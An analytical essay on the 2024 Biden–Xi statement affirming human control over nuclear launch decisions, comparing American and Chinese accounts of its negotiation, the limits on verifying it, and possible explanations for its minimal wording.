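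A second sensor is much more valuable if its errors are independent of the first's. If the president waited for another system with the same error rates to confirm the alarm, a double alarm would be real about 99% of the time, because the two would almost never be wrong together. The American rule that two different kinds of sensor must agree rests on this reasoning. But if one AI model interpreted the data from both, and 1 in 100 of the events that fooled the first system also fooled the second, only about 50% of double alarms would be real. The engineers might not discover that the errors overlapped until a false alarm occurred in actual use.

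The result also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a severe crisis, real attacks might make up 1 event in 1,000, and a single alarm would then be real about 91% of the time. A human can contribute most to estimating this prior likelihood, by asking whether the other side has any reason to attack today and whether the reported attack makes sense. But the estimate is easy to get wrong under pressure, and a leader who already expected the worst would find the alarm convincing.

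In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Petrov had no authority to use nuclear weapons; his job was to assess the warning and report it. A government could replace him with software without departing from the Lima statement, but the 2022 US formula would require it to keep a human in that role.

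### AI in the systems that exist

The calculation matters most for a country that plans to act on a warning before the missiles land. The U.S. Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that the United States does not rely on launching during an attack, and that in the most plausible scenarios the president would have time for full deliberation. If so, the United States has less need for AI to save a few minutes, and its forces can wait for confirmation.

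China appears to be moving the other way, towards the early warning counterstrike that the Pentagon has described. Even if its satellites send an alert as fast as reported, China would have only about twenty-five minutes of a missile's thirty-minute flight to do everything else, including launching its own missiles. This creates an incentive to automate the assessment, but it is not evidence that China has done so, because neither an infrared satellite nor a launch-on-warning doctrine requires AI.

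On the American side, there is more evidence of plans than of working systems. The Pentagon's strategy for a joint command network, which is to include nuclear command, has three parts: "sense", "make sense" and "act". Fujimoto and Benz place AI at the centre of the second. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a way to guide its investments in the network and measure its progress, so the programme was evidently some way from completion. "Make sense" is close to "informing" in the 2022 formula, so the American promise and plan cover the same work. They are compatible if officers continue to review what the software produces.

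Militaries already use AI in non-nuclear command systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list American examples, including Project Maven, which the armed forces have deployed, and a Chinese one, ChatBIT, which had reached the demonstration stage. The list relies on public information up to 2024 and includes no nuclear systems. General-purpose models have since spread further. Lawfare reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the leading models would "very soon" be on every classified and unclassified network in his department.

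AI could influence nuclear decisions through non-nuclear systems, and this would be easy to miss. An analyst who used a language model to summarise Chinese troop movements would not be working on a nuclear system, but the summary might reach the president an hour before a warning did and change how he interpreted that warning. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI has little part in crisis decision support, which may be correct for dedicated nuclear systems but does not account for this kind of influence.

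### Why outsiders cannot check, and what they might check instead

Nuclear inspectors usually have something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed, looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. AI has no such signature, so researchers are trying to predict a model's behavior from its internal structure, but they have not yet produced evidence that the whole field would accept.

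Even if inspectors could read the software perfectly, secrecy would still be an obstacle and their findings would soon be out of date, the same problems that made the 1998 targeting pledge impossible to check. What they learned could also help their own government attack the system. They would have to assess the people using it too, because a duty officer can be present in the room and on the organisation chart yet approve every recommendation within three seconds. Neither government is likely to admit inspectors under these conditions, and a refusal would not be evidence of cheating.

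Satellites can partly check a promise of human control. If a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles, somebody has to bring the two together before any computer can fire them, and other governments have a chance of noticing. China traditionally stored them apart, which gave some physical support to its promise years before it made one. That support weakens as China places more warheads on missiles, and it is absent in the United States, which keeps its land-based missiles on daily alert. The Arms Control Association argues that governments could confidently verify a freeze on strategic launchers by their own national means. A freeze would not show how the command centre's software works, but it might reduce the fear that drives countries to automate.

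The two governments could also tell each other which steps require a person, how they test AI before use and what they do when sensors disagree. Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures of this sort, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. Neither side could prove that the other's description was true, but it would still be more informative than the Lima statement. A false description would require officials to lie about particular procedures, whereas "human control" is vague enough to cover almost anything. The Arms Control Association favors going further, with a negotiated binding declaration and operational best practices. A binding text would make a violation more politically damaging but no easier to detect.

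Advance notice of missile tests directly addresses the false alarms, since a launch that both sides expect is much less likely to look like an attack. But it works only if governments give the notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China reportedly gave the United States little warning of a submarine-launched missile test on 6 July 2026.

Some checks could operate inside one country. The Senate committee's bill, as Liang describes it, would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI. A record of near misses might be the best available evidence of whether human review works. Congress could see it under secrecy rules that would exclude any foreign inspector. Beijing would therefore learn little from it, and Americans would gain no comparable view of the Chinese system.

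## The American account of how the wording was obtained and what it meant

American officials wanted more from China than they got in Lima. The policy they hoped Beijing would copy was only a few years old. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to employ nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalls in the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI* that he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States declare it would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. People at the Department of Defense thought the proposal was strange. He says it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they "had bigger fish to fry".

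Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, adds in the same interview that the sentence is part of a paragraph about unintended escalation, such as the accidental use of a nuclear weapon. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise in August 2022. American officials then tried to extend the promise to other countries.

### The clause that Washington withdrew

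American officials first tried to do this through a text that many countries could endorse. In February 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague. The draft, a non-binding set of principles written in Washington, included a statement about keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, based on the three-state promise. By mid-November, Breaking Defense reported, 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, but the American drafters had removed the nuclear statement.

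Jenkins explained the removal at the United Nations on 13 November. She said many governments had welcomed the statement, but consultations had made clear that the subject of AI and nuclear weapons "requires much more discussion". The United States had removed the statement so that it "did not become a stumbling block" for countries that might endorse the rest.

Jenkins did not name the countries that had objected. Sullivan has since written that Russia opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, but Russia was never likely to endorse an American declaration, so she probably meant others. The removal therefore suggests that China was not alone in its caution. It was also awkward for Washington, because two days later, at Woodside, Biden's team was still interested in a nuclear commitment from China that it had just stopped asking of much friendlier governments.

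### Woodside and the public appeals

The administration had been raising the subject in public for months. In May 2023 Vaddi told The Japan Times (2023) that nuclear-armed states had to discuss the use of AI for decisions in a crisis. In a speech on arms control the following month, according to the Deccan Herald, Sullivan sought a global accord that AI programs could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop.

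Shortly before the Woodside summit, the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unidentified sources, that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. The specialists Breaking Defense interviewed doubted there would be a ban, although Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Tong Zhao thought the two governments might not be ready for a formal agreement on AI.

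Zhao was right, and the Woodside meeting led to no formal discussions on nuclear command. According to a New York Times report quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, Biden's aides said that Sullivan would instead keep talking with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. The subject moved into this private channel, and there is much less public evidence about those talks than about the appeals other officials made in the meantime.

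Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, made one of these appeals in an online briefing in early May 2024. The News International quotes him saying that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". He thought such a statement would be especially welcome from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The News International and Asia Financial both quote him calling human control of nuclear weapons "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour".

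*US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* (Capelouto, 2024) reported that officials did not expect any pledges from the Geneva talks on 14 May. The Japan Times (2024) described a seven-hour meeting with about nine officials on each side, who stressed a shared desire to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. Later accounts are less favourable. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. McGuire complains that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats.

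On 24 June 2024, Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's director of technology, made the most direct American statement about China's position. He told a conference in Washington that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that all countries "should sign up to that". According to The Washington Times (2024), he added that China did not agree and had rejected such limits in Geneva.

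This last claim is important, but the evidence for it is thin. The newspaper quotes Chhabra on the American policy but only paraphrases what he said about China's. In September, GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) repeated that Beijing had refused, but it too quoted Chhabra only on the American policy, so it does not confirm the paraphrase. The claim also conflicts with the general belief, reported by Reuters, that the Geneva talks had not touched on nuclear decisions.

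These reports are easier to reconcile if China rejected particular wording and not the general idea. The Washington Times described the American goal as a commitment to keep humans in the loop for actions related to nuclear command and control. A Chinese diplomat could share the wish to avoid a computer-triggered war, turn down that commitment in May, and accept a shorter sentence in November without contradicting himself. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said at the same conference where Chhabra spoke that China was reluctant to discuss limits on its arsenal but might be prepared to talk about other nuclear issues, including AI. China's refusal of the longer wording at Seoul in September is consistent with this reading.

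### Sullivan's briefing in Lima

Sullivan briefed reporters after Biden and Xi met, and the White House transcript is the fullest American explanation from that day. He introduced the Lima statement as "an important step forward" on AI safety and risk. A reporter then asked him to "put a little more meat on the bone" and say how imminent the threat was.

He answered the first part by saying that, to reduce nuclear risk together, "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there", and that human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was a straightforward place to begin. He said agreement on it indicated that the two countries were building a foundation for work on nuclear risk reduction and AI safety. He did not describe any change that either country would make to its forces.

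Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about a "long-term strategic risk" that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in these fields. On this account, the agreement mattered mainly because the two governments agreed at all.

Another reporter asked whether nuclear risk reduction meant arms control. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which covers practices that help to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. An agreement to announce missile tests in advance, for example, would reduce risk without removing any warheads. He then said, "I'm not projecting that there will be further steps." He said responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards such steps,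 but China would decide for itself whether to do so.

The same reporter asked whether and how Beijing had changed its stance since Seoul. Sullivan said that he could not speak to Chinese decision-making. Another reporter said that he had obviously negotiated the agreement ahead of time and asked whether China's position had moved. Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He left the reporters "to fill in the gaps". He did not dispute that the two sides had negotiated, which supports the evidence from the matching readouts that they settled the wording before the presidents met.

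When asked about assurances from Trump's team, Sullivan said "No, obviously not", but he expected much of Biden's foreign policy to carry forward "in the natural course of things".

### How long it took and what was left out

Later American accounts differ about how long the negotiation took and what it produced. Sullivan discussed it in an essay, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), and a few weeks later in a PBS television interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026). McGuire, who had led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, returned to the subject in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

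| Account | Time it took | Description of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan in his essay | "more than a year" | a "simple joint statement" |
| Sullivan on PBS | "nearly a year" | the decision "would never be handed over to an AI" |
| Vaddi in ChinaTalk | "a couple of years" | "I wouldn't call it an agreement" |
| McGuire in his article | not stated | the decision "would always be made by a human" |

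The durations probably differ because the speakers count from different starting points. Vaddi seems to count from the 2022 review. Sullivan's speech came about seventeen months before Lima. Woodside came almost exactly a year before, so a negotiation would have taken nearly a year if it began just after Woodside and more than a year if it began just before. None of the speakers says how many times the two sides met on the subject or exchanged drafts, so "a year of negotiation" may mean a few conversations spread over twelve months.

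The descriptions of the outcome are a bigger problem because they overstate what the two leaders agreed. "Never" and "always" imply a promise, but Biden and Xi affirmed a need. Journalists have gone further. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. McGuire calls that "profoundly wrong" as an account of the American position, because he expects AI to greatly improve early warning and detection. He wants the decision to use the weapons to stay with the president.

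Vaddi says the most of the three about what was lost. He says the United States sought a statement similar to its own and obtained a "much simpler, less expansive" one, but he doesn't say which side removed the parts about informing and executing the decision. The Chinese may have removed them, or the Americans may have concluded that Beijing would never accept them and offered a shorter text. Sullivan's advice to start with basic principles fits the second possibility, though it would also be a natural way to present a concession.

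The cuts may not have mattered much to McGuire, at least. The Lima statement covers roughly what he had proposed in 2021, a human decision to use nuclear weapons. He told ChinaTalk that once a nuclear war had begun, AI would probably make many decisions, potentially including further decisions to use nuclear weapons, "but not the initial one". His view is looser than the 2022 formula, which required a human in the loop "in all cases". If other American negotiators shared it, they could have given up the longer wording and still believed they had secured the essential point.

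### Why it was difficult, and whether it was a beginning

Sullivan concedes in his essay that the Lima statement looks like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", but says it was hard to obtain because Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and because bilateral talks on AI and nuclear security would "open daylight" between China and Russia. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* quotes him as saying that Beijing views any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought that Xi and Wang had sincerely authorised cooperation on AI but felt much less urgency about it than the Americans did.

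McGuire agrees that China distrusts arms control and attributes this to its leaders never having been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. That crisis frightened both the United States and the Soviet Union, and nine months later, in 1963, they signed their first agreements on crisis communications and nuclear testing.

Sullivan saw the Lima statement as "a breaking of the seal", proof that the rivals could agree on something about AI, and he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue. McGuire, by contrast, considers it sensible but not a template for harder agreements, because those would probably constrain China's development of AI. He thinks nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one" even among military uses of AI, since neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in other military uses.

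The evidence from Lima supports McGuire's argument more than Sullivan's. A government that agrees to a statement it can already satisfy has not shown that it would accept one that required concessions. Sullivan's point is weaker but still useful. If Chinese officials suspected a trap in even so modest a proposal, agreeing to it and suffering no harm might make them less suspicious of the next. Only a second agreement that required more of Beijing would test that.

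### Deeks's explanation of the 2023 failure

Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, tried to explain the failure at Woodside in Lawfare soon afterward. She noted that the two governments had apparently had few direct conversations about military AI, which made even a non-binding statement ambitious. She added that the United States had already promised on its own to keep a human in the loop, so it would not have given up anything by repeating the promise jointly with China. That might have made the offer less attractive to Beijing.

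Deeks also suggested that "reactive devaluation", a bias that leads people to value a proposal less because an adversary made it, might have played a part. For instance, a Chinese diplomat who would sign a sentence drafted by Brazil might distrust the same sentence if it came from Washington. This differs from the point about concessions, because a larger American concession would make the exchange fairer, but someone affected by the bias would discount that offer too.

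The Lima meeting is evidence against the first explanation, at least in a strict form. In November 2024 the United States was still committed to keeping a human in the loop, and a White House framework had applied the rule to federal agencies only weeks before. Washington therefore had no new nuclear concession to make, yet Xi affirmed the sentence. The United States may have offered something else in return. The neighbouring passage on military AI uses China's phrase about a "prudent and responsible" attitude, which could have been part of a trade. Sullivan did not mention any trade at his briefing, and he said Biden had defended the export controls when Xi objected to them.

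Reactive devaluation is harder to refute because it predicts reluctance, not permanent refusal. It could explain both the year's delay and the final wording, since a sentence without "in the loop" looks less like an American policy that China has been made to copy. But an ordinary disagreement about content would produce the same delay and cuts. Sullivan's remark about a trap doesn't clearly support Deeks, because suspicion isn't always a bias. A country with a much smaller arsenal has good reason to ask why the stronger side wants a restriction.

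The best test would be to compare the sentence that Washington offered in 2023 with the one that Xi affirmed in 2024. If they were the same, China's earlier refusal cannot have been about the content, and Deeks's emphasis on distrust would look much stronger, although the timing might also have mattered. If the American offer at Woodside was the full 2022 formula, China may simply have objected to the words about informing and executing, and distrust would not be needed to explain the refusal. Vaddi recalls that the United States wanted a statement similar to its own, which suggests that it offered the full formula but does not prove it.

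Deeks thought it might take a while for the two governments to reach a shared view about "keeping autonomy out of nuclear C2", or command and control. They still have not publicly done so, because the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But they agreed on that narrower point within a year, despite the distrust she described.

### What one side's testimony can establish

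American officials are good witnesses to what they asked for. Sullivan, Dean and Chhabra made their requests publicly before Lima, so the evidence that Washington sought a commitment from China doesn't depend on later memories. The officials are also credible when they play down their own success. Sullivan had good reason to promote the Geneva talks, yet he wrote that they "didn't produce any significant results". Vaddi helped conduct the diplomacy but declines to call its result an agreement.

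The American accounts are weaker evidence of China's reasons for hesitating. In Lima, Sullivan would not speak for Chinese decision-makers, but by 2026 he was attributing their hesitation to scepticism and to Russia. He may have felt freer to speak after leaving office, or he may have been giving his own interpretation of what he had heard in the talks. His view is useful because few Americans spent as much time with Wang, but he does not cite any Chinese official as the source of those reasons.

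Sullivan and McGuire were also each arguing for a policy when they gave their accounts. Sullivan wanted Trump to resume talks, and his case is stronger if the agreement took long effort to win from a reluctant Beijing. McGuire wanted tighter export controls, and it suits him to treat the agreement as a special case. Both accounts may still be true. But Sullivan, McGuire and Vaddi served in the same administration, so where their accounts agree, they may only be repeating a view common among colleagues.

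The American testimony does not establish whether China's position changed. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, described the Lima agreement as following months of reported Chinese resistance, and Sullivan's comparison with Woodside also suggests a change. But that comparison shows only that the two governments had no agreed sentence in November 2023 and had one a year later. Xi's government may have changed its mind, or it may have held the same view throughout and waited for wording it could accept. Settling the question would require the drafts or an account from a Chinese negotiator.

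## The Chinese account and the explanations for the minimal wording

No Chinese negotiator appears to have given a public account of the Lima statement comparable to Sullivan's. The evidence for Beijing's view consists mainly of official texts on related subjects and articles by scholars who do not speak for the government.

### An item of AI cooperation

Beijing presented the sentence as part of the two countries' cooperation on AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs put it in the AI paragraph of its spokesperson's overview. The overview also lists the dialogues that the presidents valued, including those on military relations, trade and finance, and the fields in which they saw progress: counternarcotics, climate change, AI and exchanges between the two peoples. Neither list includes talks on nuclear arms, and neither does the long account of disagreements, which runs from Taiwan to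 cyberattacks. Xinhua's brief from Lima had a headline about AI cooperation and first mentioned nuclear weapons in the second paragraph.

American officials, including Sullivan in his briefing, also linked the sentence to nuclear policy. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes an American description of it as "an important statement about the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine".

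Whether the sentence is treated as an AI agreement or a nuclear one could affect later talks. An AI agreement leads naturally to more talks on AI, where China is one of the two strongest countries. A nuclear agreement leads to questions about warning systems, alert levels and perhaps eventually the size of the two arsenals. But Beijing may not have had this in mind. The sentence responded to a fear about AI, and the White House also put the sentence in the AI passage of its own readout.

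### Later official statements

Chinese officials had a standard wording on military AI before Lima and have kept using it. On 30 November 2023, two weeks after the Woodside summit, a reporter asked the defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, about reports that China and the United States might agree to limit unsupervised military AI. According to a transcript on the Chinese military's website, Wu replied with general principles, including that "relevant weapon systems" should always remain under human control, and did not mention nuclear command. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), a summary of his remarks, mentions neither Lima nor nuclear weapons.

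This formula applies to weapon systems, whereas the Lima statement applies to a decision. The formula also does not specify which systems are "relevant". If they include nuclear missiles, Xi affirmed little in Lima that China had not already said in general terms. If they do not, he extended the principle to China's most sensitive weapons. The officials' wording is compatible with both readings.

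In February 2026, Shen set out China's nuclear policy at length to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In that speech, *中国裁军事务大使沈健在2026年裁军谈判会议高级别周全会的发言* (Shen, 2026), he discussed AI in a separate passage on emerging technologies and did not cite the Lima statement in either the nuclear or the AI passage. He did cite another joint commitment, the five nuclear-weapon states' promise to suspend nuclear tests, and urged Washington to reaffirm it, but he had a particular reason to do so because the United States had accused China of testing. The omission of Lima is therefore only weak evidence, though it is consistent with Beijing's treatment of the sentence as an AI matter.

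One official has come closer to addressing decision support. In March 2026, asked by a reporter about the American military's use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised letting AI excessively influence decisions about war and letting algorithms control life and death. Software can influence a decision without making it, so his criticism covers more than the Lima wording. But he was criticising the United States, not describing a rule for China's own nuclear command.

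These are only a few statements, and other Chinese officials may have cited the Lima statement elsewhere. A government can also keep a commitment without repeating it.

### Unofficial readings

Chinese scholars have discussed the statement more openly. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter that collected several of their views around Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing, notes that these views do not reflect official policy but help to shape the domestic debate. Some of the scholars also have long experience of talking to Americans. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI since October 2019 between their centre at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Scholars with that experience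 may be more willing to extend the agreement than the officers who would have to apply it.

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, published the most detailed proposal in May 2026. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) calls the Lima statement "a clear red line" and proposes extending it to other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and then to the United Nations. Britain and France would give up nothing by agreeing because they promised more in 2022, so Russia's agreement would matter most. Sun would also apply the principle to other strategic systems with a strong deterrent effect, but he would leave it to Track 2 talks to define them.

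He also wants the two countries to divide nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps and assess the risks of each. For missile warning, this could mean asking separately whether AI may filter the satellite data, estimate the size of the attack or rank the possible responses. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command "unrealistic" and thinks both governments should also weigh AI's benefits. Yet he advises them to deepen the existing principle "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues", and he expects mutual transparency to remain difficult. This is in some tension with his step-by-step proposal, because officials cannot assess the risk at each step of a command system unless someone tells them the steps.

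Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views of 14 May 2026 appear in the newsletter, includes "AI-related red lines in nuclear command" in a limited agenda for talks, along with subjects such as cyberattacks, fraud and the protection of critical infrastructure. She does not say where the red lines should be. She insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States defined on its own. Her warning is about reviews of AI technology in general, but it would apply equally well to a nuclear formula that Washington wrote in 2022 and then asked others to copy.

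Qi Haotian's chapter on military AI in the Tsinghua collection gives the clearest account of the limits of the Lima wording. He calls the statement an important political foundation, although he misdates it to December 2024. He argues that AI's role in strategic affairs is "not simply a matter of 'controlling the button'", because armed forces build it into many parts of large systems of people and machines. A leader could keep control of the button and still receive biased advice from an opaque algorithm, or act on data that an enemy had faked.

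Qi proposes a narrow communication channel for incidents that involve AI. In the first hours of an incident, each government would report when the anomaly occurred, which sector it affected, how confident the government was about the cause, whether there were signs of faked data, and what it had done to stop the problem spreading. Neither would try to assign blame at that stage. The channel would cover some of what the Lima statement leaves out, because it is meant to correct the information leaders act on.

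Arms-control scholars describe the Chinese system differently. Niu (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*, reports that Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist on nuclear escalation, considers China's nuclear command highly centralised and designed more to prevent mistaken launches than to guarantee that a launch takes place. Wu has nevertheless identified ways it could fail. If leaders feared losing contact with their forces, they might authorise regional commanders in advance to launch, and those commanders might act on bad information. If China adopted launch on warning, a false alarm could start a war. If Wu is right about the present system, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons would require China to give up little, because its system is already designed for centralised control.

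Niu, a doctoral candidate at Tsinghua who also works for a mediation organisation, calls the Lima statement a "verbal consensus". In early 2025 he doubted whether it would last under Trump. If Tong Zhao is right that many Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy, even well-connected scholars may be inferring Beijing's motives from the same public texts that foreigners use.

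### Six explanations for the short text

The United States wanted a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision, but the statement affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Any explanation has to account for that difference. Each of the six below uses an inference to connect a documented fact or attitude to the wording. The inference is the weak part in every case, because neither government seems to have published its reasons.

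| Explanation | What documents or public statements show | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about China's command system | China publishes few operational details | The longer text threatened to expose more |
| Fear of arms-control talks | China refuses three-way talks on its arsenal | Beijing saw the longer text as a step towards them |
| Room for AI in early warning and decision support | China did not join the Seoul text; some Chinese scholars see benefits in AI | The government was protecting plans of its own |
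| No first use as the proper remedy | Chinese officials repeatedly propose a treaty on it | This made them resist other measures |
| American reluctance to limit modernisation | The United States is investing in AI for command and in missile defence | American negotiators shortened the text themselves |
| The need for a result at a last meeting | Biden was about to leave office, with no assurance from Trump's team | The deadline made Washington accept less |

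### Secrecy and the fear of arms control

The longer formula would have revealed very little about Chinese nuclear command. Britain and France adopted it without describing a single system, and it provides for no inspections. China is secretive about its nuclear command, and Niu finds it understandable that a country with a relatively small arsenal is uncomfortable releasing much. But this secrecy better explains the absence of things that neither formula contains, such as a list of automated functions or a way to check compliance.

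It may have mattered indirectly if Beijing was thinking about the talks that would follow. Officials would have to meet to agree on which actions are covered by a promise about "all actions critical to informing" a decision, and they might soon be discussing how China detects an attack and how quickly its missiles can fire. A Chinese official worried about this would have preferred a sentence that needed no further explanation.

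China has explicitly refused to negotiate over numbers. Shen told the United Nations in 2025, in *中国裁军大使沈健在第80届联大一委关于核裁军问题的专题发言*, that it was neither reasonable nor realistic to ask China to join three-way talks with the United States and Russia, which hold over 90% of the world's nuclear weapons. China also has an old grievance about technical cooperation. Niu recounts that American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together from 1995 to 1998 on arms-control verification and the protection of nuclear materials. The exchange ended after the Cox Report, a congressional document, accused China of acquiring nuclear technology through espionage. Niu believes the episode still makes Beijing less willing to discuss nuclear risks with Washington.

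However, China has not avoided all such discussions. The Japan Times (2022) reported that in January 2022 Fu Cong, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers discuss outer space, missile defence and "even AI". Beijing held nuclear arms talks with Washington in November 2023. Niu lists regular official arms control consultations with the European Union and five European countries, and says that China was willing to restart the laboratory exchange if Washington agreed that it was legal and mutually beneficial.

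These examples suggest that Beijing objects to particular agendas more than to nuclear talks in general. Fu's agenda would have covered American missile defence as well as AI, and he proposed it for a group of five in which China would not face the United States alone. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) also predicted that the leaders would not discuss China's warhead numbers at the Beijing summit, although American negotiators wanted them to. It suggested that they could still make progress by sharing their concerns about AI and nuclear escalation. Human control of nuclear weapons belongs with those concerns. The longer text limited no weapons, so if China feared arms control, it must have feared what the text would lead to.

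### Room for AI

The Biden–Xi statement omits the Seoul text's words about informing and executing a decision, which correspond closely to the areas where AI would be most useful, such as early warning and decision support. China did not endorse the Seoul text in September 2024, but affirmed the Biden–Xi statement two months later. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024) describes the Seoul text in its headline as a ban, which is too strong because the text calls for human control and involvement, and an officer can meet that requirement while using AI.

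The main difficulty with this explanation is that China could have promised to keep a person in the loop and still used AI to interpret information for commanders. The United States has made that promise, and the Pentagon plans to use AI in this way. The explanation therefore works only if Beijing wanted to remove people from part of the work or feared that others would later interpret the promise more strictly. There is no public evidence that it wanted to remove them. The fear of a stricter interpretation is easier to believe, since even American officials have left it unclear how much of a role the person in the loop must have.

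China's need for fast retaliation is also in dispute. Niu reports that Chinese experts at a Track 2 meeting in Shanghai in March 2024 thought launch on warning would become less likely as the arsenal grew. A country with very few missiles may feel that it must fire them before they are destroyed, and a larger arsenal eases that pressure. The Pentagon, however, sees the build-up as part of a move towards faster retaliation. Niu advises Beijing to clarify that its new silos do not mean launch on warning. If the Shanghai experts were right, China had less reason to automate its warning system or to resist the longer wording.

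Sun's judgement that a full ban is unrealistic supports this explanation only modestly. He wrote as a scholar, eighteen months after Lima, and the United States had not proposed a full ban.

### No first use and the seat belt

Of the explanations on the Chinese side, the preference for no first use has the strongest official record. China announced the policy on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964 and proposed a treaty on it to the other nuclear powers in 1994. In February 2026, responding to American doubts, Shen said that if Washington does not find the pledge credible, the nuclear-weapon states can negotiate a treaty.

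Such a treaty would arguably also reduce the danger from AI. A leader who trusted it would think a surprise attack very unlikely and would be slower to believe an alarm. As in the worked example of missile warning, the same alarm is far more likely to be false when attacks are rare, so anything that credibly lowered the expectation of attack would give a leader good reason to wait for confirmation.

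A no-first-use policy does not specify who or what makes the decision to launch. A faulty program could fire a missile while its operators sincerely but mistakenly believed that the other side had fired first. No first use and human control address different failures, and a country could adopt both. China also preferred no first use long before 2024, when Xi affirmed the Lima statement without any mention of it. That preference might explain why Beijing had little enthusiasm for the American proposal, but it doesn't explain why the informing and executing parts were missing from the statement.

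A related Chinese attitude fits the wording better. According to Niu, Beijing prefers to discuss crisis prevention and root causes, while Washington prefers to discuss how to manage particular situations. He reports that Chinese experts compare American risk reduction to a seat belt that lets the United States drive recklessly around China in greater safety. Shen expressed the same attitude officially in 2025, when he said that preventing crises should take priority over managing them and called it hypocritical to provoke confrontation while asking for "guardrails".

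The longer American formula regulates how a command system should work after a crisis has begun. The Lima statement is a general principle, similar to other declarations that China likes to make, including the 2022 joint statement on nuclear war, for which Niu says Beijing pushed hard. A Chinese negotiator may therefore have considered the text normal, even though it looks minimal to an American one.

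This explanation also has limits. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes a paper called "Reducing Nuclear Risks" among its submissions for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the government does not reject the subject. In September 2024 China notified the United States and several other countries before it tested an intercontinental missile, a practical measure of the kind Washington favours. Niu counts the notification as prevention because it avoids a misunderstanding. By the same reasoning, a rule that an officer must check every missile warning would also be prevention, so Beijing could have accepted the longer wording on its own terms.

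### Washington's part in the wording

American reluctance is the weakest of the six explanations. The United States had already adopted the longer formula for its own forces, and Vaddi recalls that Washington wanted a broader text. McGuire's relaxed view of AI use after the first nuclear strike suggests that some negotiators may not have pushed hard for the missing words, which is different from wanting them removed.

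Reluctance on both sides better explains why the text did not go beyond the American formula. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi writes that neither country is willing to make concessions over its advantage in military AI. He worries that AI will help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, leaving the weaker side to choose between using its weapons and losing them. A sentence on that danger would have mattered greatly to China and would have constrained the United States. Neither readout contains one, and there is no public evidence that Beijing asked for it.

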